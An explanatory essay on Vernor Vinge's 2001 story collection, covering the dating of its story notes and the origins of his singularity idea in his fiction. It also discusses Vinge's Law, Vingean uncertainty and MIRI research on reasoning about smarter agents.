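# "The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge" (2001) and Vinge's story notes on the singularity

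## The 2001 book and when its notes were written

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer. He earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, San Diego, in 1971, moved into computer science a few years later, and taught at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full time. Three of his novels won the Hugo Award, science fiction's best-known prize. Outside science fiction, people know him mainly for the idea of a technological singularity. *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, published by Tor Books in 2001, collects seventeen of his stories with his own short introductions and afterwords. In these notes he discusses the singularity as a writer who kept running into the idea while plotting stories.

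In *Vernor Vinge* (2003), an interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke for the magazine Strange Horizons, Vinge defined the singularity as the creation of superhuman intelligence, after which the world is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity". Such an intelligence, whether a machine or an augmented person, would be smarter than humans in every way that we think of humans as smart and creative. Vinge thought it very likely that people would be able to create one fairly soon. He held that this would differ in kind from other technical advances because people living before it cannot foresee the world that follows.

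The name comes from this limit. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), his notes for a talk to a computing conference, Vinge took the word by analogy from physics. He also made the claim more cautiously there, writing that what comes after is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than what followed earlier advances. The difference is fairly large for a novelist. Nobody can honestly write about an unknowable future, but a writer can still guess, though probably badly, at one that is only less knowable.

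One way to reach the singularity is artificial intelligence, a separate mind that people build. Another is intelligence amplification (IA), which uses technology to raise the intelligence of an existing human or animal. In the 2005 talk notes, Vinge imagined IA as the "radical endpoint" of research on how people and computers work together, and he listed his own story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee linked to a computer, as an example.

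Vinge wrote hard science fiction, in which a writer extrapolates consistently from present technology and sets the story in the resulting world. If the writer extends computing far enough, that world includes characters more intelligent than the writer, which is why a collection of short stories is relevant to the singularity.

### Seventeen stories, and two left out

Author Wars' bibliographic entry for *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* lists the first edition as a November 2001 hardcover edited by James Frenkel. In the page-by-page index by Locus, the science fiction trade magazine, a foreword begins on page 13 and the first story on page 15, so the foreword is at most two pages long. The last story begins on page 409 of 464.

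Some sources give other dates. The review in the trade magazine Publishers Weekly (*The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*) gives 3 January and 320 pages. Kirkus Reviews (2001), in a review from its 1 December 2001 issue, gives 1 January 2001 and 416 pages. Neither page count fits the hardcover, because 320 pages would leave no room for the closing novella and 416 would leave only eight pages for it. November 2001 is the date to use. Tor's Orb imprint published a paperback in August 2002 (Bookwire, *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*), and the British bookseller Blackwell's lists another from May 2008 (*The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*).

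The stories run from "Apartness", which appeared in the British magazine New Worlds in June 1965, to "Fast Times at Fairmont High", a novella first published in this book. Vinge co-wrote two of them: "The Peddler's Apprentice" with Joan D. Vinge, then his wife, and "Just Peace" with William Rupp.

*The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* omits two of his stories, "True Names" and "Grimm's Story". The publisher's description, still on Macmillan's page for the book, wrongly says that it contains "all his short fiction" and calls it definitive. The Publishers Weekly reviewer noted both omissions and called the collection "not quite definitive", and the Locus indexer accurately described it as containing "most of Vinge's short fiction".

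The *Collected Stories* leaves out "True Names", Vinge's 1981 novella about hackers in a shared virtual world and probably his most famous piece of short fiction, because Tor published it in a separate book with essays by other people (SF Encyclopedia, *Vinge, Vernor*). Locus dates that book to December 2001, one month after the *Collected Stories*.

The omission of "Grimm's Story" (1968) is harder to explain. Vinge (1993), in *Bibliography for Vernor Vinge*, describes it as roughly the first half of his 1969 novel *Grimm's World*, so he may have thought of it as part of a novel by then. But he did include "The Barbarian Princess", which is the opening part of the revised version of the same novel.

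### The two earlier paperbacks

Most of the book had already appeared in book form. Baen Books, an American science fiction publisher, issued *True Names ... and Other Dangers* in November 1987 and *Threats ... and Other Promises* in November 1988. Black Gate's *Vintage Treasures* describes both as paperback originals. In his May 1993 bibliography, Vinge ended the contents list for each Baen collection with the words "original commentary", so he was publishing notes to his stories at least fourteen years before the Tor book.

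The commentary was brief. Author Wars lists a short untitled introduction to each story in the 1987 volume, *True Names ... and Other Dangers*, and an afterword to one of them, "Long Shot". It lists an untitled essay of one or two pages before each of the seven stories in the 1988 volume, *Threats ... and Other Promises*, for a total of seven to fourteen pages.

The table lists the stories in the order they appear in the 2001 book. It uses the contents list from Locus and the collections as Vinge listed them.

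| Story, in the order of 2001 | First published | Earlier Baen collection |
|---|---|---|
| "Bookworm, Run!" | 1966 | 1987 |
| "The Accomplice" | 1967 | none |
| "The Peddler's Apprentice" | 1975 | 1987 |
| "The Ungoverned" | 1985 | 1987 |
| "Long Shot" | 1972 | 1987 |
| "Apartness" | 1965 | 1988 |
| "Conquest by Default" | 1968 | 1988 |
| "The Whirligig of Time" | 1974 | 1988 |
| "Bomb Scare" | 1970 | none |
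| "The Science Fair" | 1971 | none |
| "Gemstone" | 1983 | 1988 |
| "Just Peace" | 1971 | 1988 |
| "Original Sin" | 1972 | 1988 |
| "The Blabber" | 1988 | 1988 |
| "Win a Nobel Prize!" | 2000 | none |
| "The Barbarian Princess" | 1986 | none |
| "Fast Times at Fairmont High" | 2001 | none |

Eleven of the seventeen stories had appeared in the Baen collections, four in the first and seven in the second. Six had not.

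The right-hand column more or less explains the apparent jumble in the middle column. Without the six additions, the stories follow the running order of the 1987 paperback, minus "True Names", and then that of the 1988 paperback, exactly as Vinge gave them in his bibliography. "Apartness", his first published story, comes sixth because it opened the second paperback. Whoever arranged the Tor book seems to have put the two older collections end to end, inserted three early stories among them, and placed the other three additions at the back.

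Part of the commentary in the 2001 book predates the paper to which people usually trace the singularity, Vinge's "The Coming Technological Singularity", which he gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. Black Gate, for one, credits that paper with bringing the term into modern use. Readers who assume that all the story notes were written in 2001 will mistake this earlier commentary for a successful theorist looking back on his youth.

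*Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a message that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky posted to a mailing list, quotes a sentence from page 47 of the 1987 paperback. In it Vinge wrote that history would reach "a kind of singularity", which he explained as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". Vinge told Blaschke that he had first used the word in this sense in 1982, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference. So Vinge had published the word, and linked it to the trouble with extrapolation, six years before the essay.

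No Baen collection carried a note to any of the six added stories, so Vinge probably wrote those notes for the 2001 book. By then the essay had been public for eight years, and he had published two long novels set in a galaxy designed to keep superhuman minds at a distance.

### Old notes, revised

At least one of the other eleven notes is not a straight reprint. Yudkowsky's message begins with a passage from what he calls the foreword to the 1987 paperback, probably the introduction to "Bookworm, Run!", since that story came first in the book. In the passage, Vinge recalls that as a boy in the 1950s he wanted the future to bring interstellar empires, supercomputers, artificial intelligence and effective immortality. Yudkowsky's copy continues, "All seemed possible, yet there were inescapable consequences of unbridled optimism", and then trails off.

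The extract on Barnes & Noble's page for *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* includes the full 2001 version of the introduction. It has the same wishes in the same words, including the bracketed remark about settling for interplanetary empires. But it has a full stop after "All seemed possible". Vinge then says that our technological success ultimately rests on intelligence, and the paragraph breaks off as he wonders what would follow if technology could increase or create intelligence.

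Unless Yudkowsky misquoted the passage, Vinge reworked it between the two books. In the older version, he warns readers before explaining what he is warning them about. In the newer one, he starts with the mechanism and lets readers work out the consequences.

The 1987 line about unbridled optimism is missing from the first story note in the Tor book, but it may appear elsewhere in the book, which has a new foreword and notes to sixteen other stories. Vinge certainly kept the idea. Four years after the book, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* included a similar phrase, "The apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism", among its glosses on the singularity.

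One changed passage shows that a note's text does not always date from the year of the collection in which the note first appeared. A statement in the 2001 book may date from 1987 or 1988, or Vinge may have added it later, even if the story already had a note. Showing that a particular remark predates the 1993 essay requires evidence of what the older text said.

Another of the few such witnesses, besides Yudkowsky, is Randy Stafford, a reader who wrote down his reactions to the second paperback in 1989 and later posted them on LibraryThing's page for *Threats and Other Promises*. He reports that Vinge wrote "Conquest by Default", a story about alien anarchists who take over the Earth, to test the tolerance that anthropologists profess towards other cultures and to make a "frontal assault" on the problem of how an anarchy could last. Stafford also reports that Vinge called "Gemstone" a mixture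 of mystery, melancholy and reminiscence, and admitted that "Just Peace" makes only simple use of its matter duplicator. These remarks date from 1988, though some or all of them may also be in the Tor book.

Stafford doesn't mention the singularity in connection with "Conquest by Default", but the Publishers Weekly reviewer of the 2001 book lists it among many stories that Vinge frames with the idea. Vinge may have added the frame after 1988, or it may already have been there and Stafford, who was more interested in the anarchists, passed over it. Stafford's silence is weak evidence, and only a comparison of the 1988 and 2001 texts would settle the question.

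Reviewers are a useful but patchy source for the 2001 notes other than the one in the extract. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews quotes Vinge calling "The Accomplice", his 1967 story about computer animation, a "most irritating combination of embarrassing gaffes and neat insights". Because Vinge is quoted directly and the story had not been collected before, the remark can stand as his view around 2001.

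The same reviewer reports that while writing "The Blabber" Vinge learned to "turn extrapolations sideways", which led him to the Zones of Thought, his fictional galaxy in which physical law limits how intelligent anything can be depending on where it is. The quoted phrase is presumably Vinge's own, but the reviewer mistakenly assigns the Zones to the *Across Realtime* books instead of the series that includes *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). The phrase's date is also uncertain. "The Blabber" had an introductory essay in 1988, so the phrase could be four years older than the first Zones novel, or Vinge could have added it once he knew what the story had led to.

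## "Bookworm, Run!" and the story John Campbell turned down

Vinge calls "Bookworm, Run!" the first story he wrote that sold, although "Apartness" was published nine months earlier. His introduction to "Bookworm, Run!" in the 2001 book, which Barnes & Noble reproduces in full, moves in a few steps from his boyhood wishes for the future to the story's plot. If technology depends on intelligence, a technology that raised intelligence would differ from all others because it would improve their source. Vinge doesn't state that last step, but he describes the story as a look at the idea.

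Vinge chose intelligence amplification over artificial intelligence because he thought the means to achieve it were nearly available. He reasoned that memory is only the retrieval of information, so he asked why hardware couldn't augment human reason. The difference between memory and reason matters a good deal in the story. Vinge had no technical knowledge of computers at the time. He now thinks this was perhaps lucky, since a better-informed boy might have been discouraged and written about punch cards.

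In 1962, in his last year of high school, Vinge planned a story about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. He thought he might be the first to write about such a link, but he wasn't. To keep things interesting where the plot sagged, he also worked out a social background in which cheap fusion power has wrecked the big electricity companies and caused a short depression. He writes that this made the story, in a sense, a sequel to Randall Garrett's "Damned If You Don't", which he admired. The plan also included experiments with chimpanzees, since scientists would surely try an intelligence amplifier on animals first.

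Vinge described all this to his younger sister, who was in tenth grade. "Except for the part about the chimpanzee, it sounds pretty dull," she told him. He had to admit she had a point, and the chimpanzee story had an obvious ending. He planned to write that one first, become famous for it, and then write "the important story", the one with a human hero. John W. Campbell, the editor of Analog and probably the most influential magazine editor in American science fiction, eventually bought the chimpanzee story and ran it in March 1966.

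### Norman and the government's files

The story takes place in 1984. Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee, lives in the Labyrinth, a maze of secret tunnels under two towns in northern Michigan, where government researchers have connected his brain to a computer. By accident they have also connected him to Files Central, which holds all the information the United States has, secret or not. The Library of Congress takes up barely a tenth of it. Norman realises the researchers have found him out and expects them to kill him, so he packs some books, a typewriter and a spare pair of Bermuda shorts, and runs.

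Norman gets through the hidden doors because the passwords are in the files. The authorities' own security systems prevent them from disconnecting him. He plans to reach Canada with the help of Soviet agents, drawing on the adventure stories that are also in his head. The Americans capture the agents, and Norman keeps running until he is too far away for the data link to work and becomes an ordinary animal again.

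Vinge shows the amplified mind by interrupting Norman's thoughts with documents. When Norman passes an army vehicle, its maintenance manual comes to mind, including the penalty for unauthorised use. When he needs a door code in a hurry, he gets a mathematical report on door codes instead and screams. He then steals a light aircraft and stalls it, even though he recalls the flying instructions perfectly.

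Norman knows far more facts than any human being but has the judgement of a bright, frightened child. A writer can portray this kind of superiority. The hardware has given Norman memory, so Vinge can make up the manuals he remembers and never has to invent reasoning beyond his own. A human hero would have been harder to write, because an adult who could already reason well would presumably do something much cleverer with the same files.

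At the end of the story, the American officials decide not to repeat the experiment on a person, because they fear that a person with Norman's powers could conquer the world. Then they learn from the memories of captured Soviet agents that the Soviet Union has already enhanced a dog and plans to enhance one of its leaders next. Now the Americans fear that they must do the same to keep up. This is already an arms race. The officials still believe that enhancing a person is dangerous, but they no longer treat the danger as a reason to hold back once the other side is going ahead.

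A reviewer at the review site The Alexandrian thinks that in this story Vinge was already asking what happens when science creates a superhuman intellect, and answering that the result would be incomprehensible, though the reviewer grants that the concept was not yet fully developed. It is fair to say that Vinge was asking the question, but that answer is hard to find in the plot. In the final scene, the officials think they know exactly what an amplified human might do, and they are afraid of it. Vinge seems to have come to the idea of incomprehensibility later, when he tried to write about such a person.

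### Campbell's letter

Vinge never wrote the important story, the sequel with the amplified human hero. He did once try "something similar", and Campbell turned it down in a letter that, as Vinge tells it, began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's account is on page 47 of the 1987 paperback *True Names ... and Other Dangers*, and the LessWrong wiki entry *Vinge law* quotes it at length.

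Later writers have simplified this in different ways. In an article reposted as Lifeboat Foundation's *Author Vernor Vinge*, he proposes a story about a human with amplified intelligence. In *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), a blog essay, he returns to the story his sister had talked him out of and tries to publish it. Vinge's own words fit a separate story better, since he says that he never wrote the sequel and calls the story Campbell rejected only similar to one. Whether he sent Campbell a finished manuscript or only an outline is less clear. "You can't write this story" would be an odd thing to tell someone who had just written it, unless Campbell meant that the attempt had failed.

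Vinge's recollection is the only evidence for the letter. Campbell died in 1971, so at least sixteen years passed before Vinge printed the quotation, although he may have kept the letter and copied from it.

The word "began" suggests that Campbell wrote more, and Vinge's next lines give some idea of what. The moral he draws is to keep supermen offstage, or to write about them as children, as Wilmar Shiras did in *Children of the Atom*, or in disguise, as Campbell did in his own story "The Idealists". Vinge adds an option "that John never mentioned to me", writing about the superman when he is senile, so Campbell had apparently mentioned the others, in this letter or elsewhere. If so, the rejection was less absolute than its opening, because Campbell thought that nobody could put an adult, undisguised superhuman at the centre of a story but knew several ways round the problem. Vinge had already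 used one of them without noticing, since Norman, who attends a "Little School" and gets straight A's, is more or less a superhuman child.

Vinge then writes the sentence about "a kind of singularity" that Yudkowsky would later quote. He says that he had attempted a straightforward extrapolation of technology and "found myself precipitated over an abyss". He had followed the method properly, and it had led him to a character he could not write. He compares his position to that of a dog, which could never predict television, though a bright fellow like Mark Twain could. Writers, he says, can at best creep up on the singularity and "hang ten at its edge".

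The passage clearly belongs to "Bookworm, Run!", since Vinge names the story and speaks of "its lesson", even if the passage opens the note to the next story. Bibliographers list an afterword only for "Long Shot" in the 1987 volume. The Tor book also seems to include the passage. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) uses a sentence from it as an epigraph in *Unpredictability of AI* and dates it to 2001, and the Lifeboat article says Vinge tells the Campbell anecdote in his story collection.

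### The argument and the chess objection

Vinge's reasoning is very compressed. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. A writer cannot work out the thoughts of a mind greater than the writer's own.
2. Once such minds exist, their decisions will shape the future.
3. So a writer cannot describe that future.

Vinge more or less assumes the second premise, and most people who accept that such minds are possible would probably grant it. The first premise is now called Vinge's Law. *Vinge law* quotes Yudkowsky's wording of it, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors.

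Authors can cheat by planting the means of solving a problem in an earlier chapter, so that the character appears to improvise, or by choosing only problems the character can solve. They can also make a brilliant-sounding plan work, though such plans often fail in life. The novelist Larry Niven has pointed out that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. These methods make a character quicker or luckier than the author, but they don't give the character an idea the author could never have had, so the premise still holds, at least for large differences in ability.

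Yampolskiy offers a proof by contradiction of something close to it. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can predict all of its decisions. The same argument applies to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making the same moves.

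A reader objected to this claim in a comment on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a page from a website that explained ideas in AI safety. The reader asked whether a person could predict every one of Deep Blue's moves by carrying out its computations with pencil and paper. In principle a person could, though it would take an absurd amount of time. The page allows for this by limiting the claim to prediction without machine aid, and to domains too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, a child can learn the best move in every position, so no superhuman player could surprise anyone. With those limits the first premise looks sound, but it concerns individual decisions, whereas Vinge's conclusion concerns the future as a whole.

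Chess counts against Vinge because predicting a player's moves is different from predicting the result. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* compares Kasparov with an ordinary player called Mr. G. When Yudkowsky tries to guess either man's next move, he can only look for the best move he can find himself, so he makes the same guess for both. He still believes that Kasparov is the better player. By this he means that the game will end in one of the positions that count as a win for Kasparov, which he can test without foreseeing any of the moves.

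Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the distinction more exact with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make at every turn, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but your forecast of the result is very different, because Deep Blue will probably beat you and RandomBlue may well not.

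A surprising move also means opposite things depending on which program makes it. If RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably drawn a bad one, and you expect to win sooner. If Deep Blue makes the same move, you should start to worry, because Deep Blue plays a move *z* only when it rates the expected value of *z* above that of every alternative, including the move you thought best. So *z* is probably better than you had realised. You can hold both sets of beliefs at once only because you cannot follow every line of play to its end. If you could, the probabilities of the moves would determine the probability of each result.

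Under Vingean uncertainty, a person grows less sure of an agent's actions and more sure of their outcome as the agent gets smarter. Arbital explicitly states that this contradicts the idea that we can know nothing about minds greater than ours.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares turned the same distinction into a research problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), their research agenda, defines Vingean reflection as the study of reliable methods for reasoning about agents more intelligent than the reasoner. The abstract of their later report, printed in MIRI's *New report* (2015), applies this to a self-improving machine that has to decide whether to trust a smarter successor. The machine cannot predict the successor's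 actions in detail. If it could, it would already be as smart, so it must reason about those actions abstractly.

The standard theory of rational choice, in which an agent maximises expected utility, does not capture this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that the theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows every consequence of what it knows. If such an agent knows that its future self will act rationally, it also knows what its future self will do. Real agents lack this knowledge. With ten possible actions and twenty possible observations, an agent has ten single actions to choose from but 10²⁰ plans that specify an action for every observation. It therefore plans in outline and trusts its later self with the details.

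Fallenstein and Soares reviewed work on agents that use formal proofs to do this. The agent tries to prove that *whatever* action its successor takes will meet the goal, rather than proving that the successor will take a particular action and that the action is safe. This runs into the Löbian obstacle. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a consistent formal system of ordinary strength can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. If an agent trusts all its successor's proofs because it trusts its own proofs, it needs that guarantee for every statement, and so ends up inconsistent. *Embedded Agency* reports results only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome rather than the best one. The distinction between actions and outcomes is clear, but using it to justify trust in a greater mind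 is still hard.

Vinge's conclusion therefore needs to be narrowed, and how much depends on what we know about the greater mind's goals. Prediction is easy in chess because everybody knows that Deep Blue's goal is to win. In a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that some predictions would hold anyway, for example that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that superintelligences would be able to make the world conform to their values, so anyone who could work out those values in advance, which is a lot to ask, could say roughly what the world would look like. The physicist Michael Nielsen replied more modestly that we can at least rule out whatever the laws of physics forbid.

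Prediction is harder in Vinge's dog example than in chess. A chess game can end in only three ways, all of which the weaker player understands, but a dog has no concept of television and so can't assign it a probability. The dog can still predict that its owner will come home with food, even though it doesn't know what a shop is. Similarly, we may be able to foresee some results of a greater mind's actions, while others may be of kinds we have no words for.

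None of this helps a novelist much, because a story consists largely of what its characters do and say. Knowing that a superhuman hero will succeed does not enable a writer to invent the hero's plans or conversation, just as knowing that Kasparov will win does not enable anyone to write down the game. Campbell's verdict on the story is therefore more convincing than Vinge's larger claim that the world "will pass beyond our understanding".

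## How the later stories worked around superhuman minds, 1970 to 2001

"Bomb Scare" (Analog, November 1970) keeps superhumans offstage and portrays them as children, two of the ways Vinge listed to get around Campbell's objection. A brutal colonising species is about to destroy the main planet of a solar system it wants, using a machine that converts mass into energy. Then an unknown ship arrives, apparently to convert the system's star in the same way, which would destroy the galaxy. The ship's builders, who turn out to be humanity's remote descendants, have supervised their own evolution for more than 100,000 years. Before the crew of two can go ahead, their mother appears behind them and demands to know what they are doing.

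The reader learns what these beings can do but almost nothing about how they think. The two on board behave like ordinary children caught doing something dangerous, and the only adult appears briefly to scold them.

In "Just Peace" (1971), written with William Rupp, Vinge moves the action away from the advanced society. Vicente "Chente" Quintero is an agent of the Canadian Hegemony, whose technology is far beyond our understanding. A duplicator makes a copy of him on New Canada, a colony 19 light years from Earth with technology at about our own level. The planet's core is about to collapse, but the colonists are too busy fighting each other to prepare. Somebody has already killed an earlier copy of Chente. He concludes that the colonists will cooperate only against a common enemy, so he becomes one and disables both sides' nuclear weapons with equipment he brought with him. *Gems From a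 Master of SF* (Brown, 2024) compares the story to James Bond, and Chente is no harder to understand than Bond. The Hegemony itself could be as strange as Vinge liked, since the reader never goes there.

"Original Sin" (1972) shows more of the advanced technology but doesn't explain it. The biologist Kekkonen has come illegally to the planet Shima to develop a drug that will lengthen its inhabitants' lives. In *Singularity*, a survey of Vinge's career, Olson describes the humans' one gadget, the 'mam'ri, as something like a pile of cloth with a sparkly light in it. They fold and finger it, and things happen. Kekkonen is afraid to use his because the police would detect it, and he would know they had when he started having very bad luck. Another character mentions spaceships as something people may barely remember. Olson admires Vinge for hinting at the scope of this technology without attempting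 the impossible job of describing it.

Olson also says that "Original Sin" takes place after the singularity, but the label is his, since Vinge first used the word in this sense ten years later. Olson also defines it more loosely, as a society whose technology has made it incomprehensible to us, while Vinge requires superhuman intelligence. The label fits the story's technology better than its characters. According to SFF Remembrance's *Original Sin*, a 2024 review, Kekkonen narrates most of the story in a snarky voice and sleeps with a policewoman who is trying to stop his experiment. He is very old but not especially post-human. "Just Peace" has the same difficulty, because we can understand the Hegemony's agent even though the Hegemony itself is beyond our understanding, which is part of what Vinge later meant by a singularity.

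The most formidable minds in "Original Sin" belong to the aliens. The Shimans have gone from the Stone Age to something like late twentieth-century America in two centuries, although none of them has ever lived longer than twenty-five months. They die when their young eat their way out of them. This short lifespan lets Vinge write about a dangerously clever species, and the plot is about whether to lengthen it with a drug. Kekkonen's employer wants humanity to have a worthy competitor. The policewoman wants Kekkonen to build a failsafe into the drug so that the Shimans never live long enough to spread to other planets. Their guide, Sirbat, speaks perfect English and always seems to be holding something back.

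"Long Shot", from the same year, comes close to the idea of the senile superman. Its main character, Ilse, is the artificial intelligence aboard a ship that carries human zygotes to Alpha Centauri because the Sun is about to destroy the Earth. Over the ten-thousand-year voyage, her hardware decays until she forgets what the mission is for, and she has to work it out again with the parts that still function. Vinge doesn't present her as superhuman, but her failing memory leaves gaps in her reasoning that a human reader can follow.

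### Suppressed progress and stasis fields

"The Peddler's Apprentice" (1975), which Vinge wrote with Joan D. Vinge, combines a world government that prevents change by keeping most of humanity at subsistence level with a stasis field, inside which time stops. The peddler Jagit Katchetooriantz uses the field to travel forward through the centuries without ageing, selling the goods of each vanished civilisation to the next. He has no customers unless civilisations change. The government captures and interrogates him through its worldwide computer network. But its rulers have survived since his last visit and he still knows the passwords, so he uses them to destroy the network.

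The Vinges tell this from the point of view of a simple young man who joins the peddler. The Alexandrian calls it a view of the singularity "through the eyes of a primitive", again applying the word "singularity" to a story that predates it. Because the apprentice comes from a backward society, he can be baffled by technology that the reader half recognises. This lets the Vinges show his confusion without having to invent something that nobody could understand.

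"The Ungoverned" (1985) belongs to a series in which the stasis field is called a "bobble", an unbreakable sphere. In the preceding novel, *The Peace War* (1984), a group calling itself the Peace Authority uses bobbles to seize power and then suppresses technology for about fifty years. "The Ungoverned" takes place some fifty years after the Authority's fall, and most of the old governments have never come back. Wil Brierson works for the Michigan State Police, now a private protection company, and has to defend its customers in Kansas when the Republic of New Mexico invades. The New Mexicans assume that people without a government have no defences, but some of the locals own weapons that no nation of the year 2000 could have withstood. By Olson's reckoning, the singularity in this series is still about a century away. The decades of suppressed technology let Vinge write about a world with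 very advanced weapons but ordinary people.

Vinge explains this story differently to different audiences. The Publishers Weekly reviewer lists it among the stories Vinge frames with the singularity in the 2001 book. But in a letter printed in the Libertarian Futurist Society's newsletter (1987), he explains it as a political argument. A character in *The Peace War* had given what he considered a typical twentieth-century liberal's view of the ungoverned, and he had meant to set out her arguments "and then step on them". His answer came too late for the novel and became this story, which he thought "maybe too polemical". He was writing to libertarians about a disappointing ending, so he had little reason to bring up superhuman minds. Still, politics seems to have been his original motive.

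The series makes its fullest use of the bobble in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), whose characters skip the singularity. They emerge to find the Earth empty and never learn for certain what happened. Vinge can describe the world before and long after the event, but he has to make the superhumans, if that is what people became, disappear in between.

War holds technology back in several other stories, though these are harder to call workarounds. A nuclear war has ruined the northern hemisphere in "Apartness" (1965) and "Conquest by Default" (1968), and "The Whirligig of Time" (1974) opens with a nuclear attack, then moves centuries ahead to an oppressive empire in space. Brown thinks that many of Vinge's wars and catastrophes are there to prevent the singularity. Austin Beeman, who reviewed the book on his site Short SF, thinks Vinge was obsessed with the aftermath of war, like many authors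 of his era, and says that the singularity "isn't really present" in the collection.

Beeman is probably right about these three stories. Nothing in their plots requires a missing superhuman, and in 1988 Vinge gave quite different reasons for "Conquest by Default". "The Science Fair" (1971), about the ownership of research, and "Gemstone" (1983), about an Antarctic rock that turns out to be alive, don't need the idea either. But Beeman goes too far if he means the whole book, since "Bomb Scare" and "The Blabber" depend on the idea.

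"The Barbarian Princess" (1986) is a subtler case. It is set on a planet with so little metal that technology has stalled at about the level of our nineteenth century. The editor of a magazine produced aboard a huge barge discovers Tatja Grimm, an ignorant but astonishingly clever young woman. He trains her to impersonate Hrala, a heroine from the magazine's stories, and she later has to keep up the act to save the crew from hostile villagers. Vinge disguises her exceptional mind and shows her through the eyes of people who don't yet know how exceptional it is.

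### The Zones of Thought

In "The Blabber" (1988), Vinge changes the laws of nature so that the limits on technology and intelligence depend on where you are in the galaxy. Hamid Thompson lives on Middle America, a human colony just inside a region called the Slow Zone, and entertains tourists who come from farther out to see how primitives live. In the Slow Zone, no ship can travel faster than light and no machine can be more intelligent than humans, however good the design. Across the nearby border, in the Beyond, faster-than-light ships and antigravity vehicles work, and artificial intelligence reaches at least the human level and improves with distance. Farther out still, in the Transcend, there are minds so powerful that they are effectively gods. A colonist who travelled towards the galactic core would eventually reach the Unthinking Depths and lose the ability to think.

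The Alexandrian points out that Middle America is such a good setting because its people are stuck but close enough to the border to know what they are missing. Hamid's way out is his pet, the Blabber, a talkative animal that looks like a cross between a dog and a seal. A visitor called Ravna&Tines offers to buy it and attacks the colony when Hamid hesitates. The Blabber is a lost member of Tines, whose species forms each person from a small pack of animals linked by high-pitched sound. The pack is cleverer than any of its members. As with Norman the chimpanzee, Vinge shows a great rise in intelligence but starts it below the human level, so that he can imagine both the beginning and the end.

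The Zones came from what Vinge's note calls turning extrapolations sideways. TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling devices, similarly describes them as a singularity that has become a boundary in space instead of time. Vinge's extrapolations had plotted progress against the date and reached the singularity within a few decades. If progress is plotted against distance from the galactic centre instead, the singularity is still there, but people can live at a safe distance from it for thousands of years.

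Kirkus Reviews implies that Vinge learned to do this while writing the story, but his own account is a little different. In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, which he wrote in 1993 for an electronic edition of the novel, Vinge says he had worked out most of the background of the Zones before he wrote "The Blabber" over the Christmas break of 1987–88. The story was a sequel to a novel he hadn't yet written.

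It isn't obvious why the same boundary should prevent both faster-than-light travel and superhuman minds. A mailing-list post, *Re: Review of Vinge's Deepness in the Sky* (1999), reports that Vinge had suggested elsewhere that the Zones are really limits on computation. Olson sees a hint of this in the novel *A Deepness in the Sky*, where the limit on computation may also rule out faster-than-light travel, so that Vinge would need only one impossible assumption. The economist Robin Hanson, whose review the post quotes, could accept limits on software as a reason for the lack of artificial intelligence, but found the lack of progress in physics more arbitrary.

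In 2009 Vinge told McCauley, in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, that the Zones were "just a fiction to make these stories possible". He took disasters more seriously. In the same interview he called the singularity the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome for the near future, and he told Reason magazine that nuclear war was the most likely threat to civilisation. So a story in which war sets technology back could also be a forecast.

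### Stopping just short

The last device is to end the story before anyone becomes superhuman. "Win a Nobel Prize!" (2000) is a letter offering a scientist a job. An infection will connect the scientist's mind to a machine and produce an idiot savant in the scientist's field. The story ends with a hint that the infection has already begun.

"Fast Times at Fairmont High" (2001) is long enough to show a whole society at this stage. Tiny networked computers cover clothes, streets and houses, so the pupils of a San Diego school can lay imaginary scenery over the real world or visit a friend as a hologram. The school also requires a project done without the network. Juan Orozco and Miriam Gu do theirs in a nature reserve, where they find a colony of intelligent mice that may have escaped from a laboratory or may be publicity for a film.

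Juan's friend Bertie Todd has been giving him a drug that improves his memory and lets him build enormous network queries. Juan gradually realises he is one of Bertie's experiments. Bertie also sits on a committee that operates a "student" at MIT, and there are hints that he is not human. Juan has visited Bertie's home only virtually, though he can't see why anyone would fake it. Vinge leaves the question open, which lets him suggest a superhuman mind while writing dialogue for a manipulative schoolboy. Juan's improvement is to his memory, as Norman's was in the story Vinge planned in 1962.

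Readers can soon compare a story set this close to the present with real events. Vinge told McCauley that *Rainbows End*, his later novel set in the same world, was going from "this is crazy" to "this is blasé" painfully fast. His earlier story "The Accomplice" (1967) had also dated. In it, a company discovers that someone has embezzled four million dollars' worth of computer time. The culprit, an employee in his nineties, has used it to make a four-hour animated film of *The Lord of the Rings*. The price of computer time is presumably one of the "embarrassing gaffes" that Vinge admits to in his note. Olson thinks the main mistake was having computer animation begin with Tolkien, when it really began with things like television commercials.

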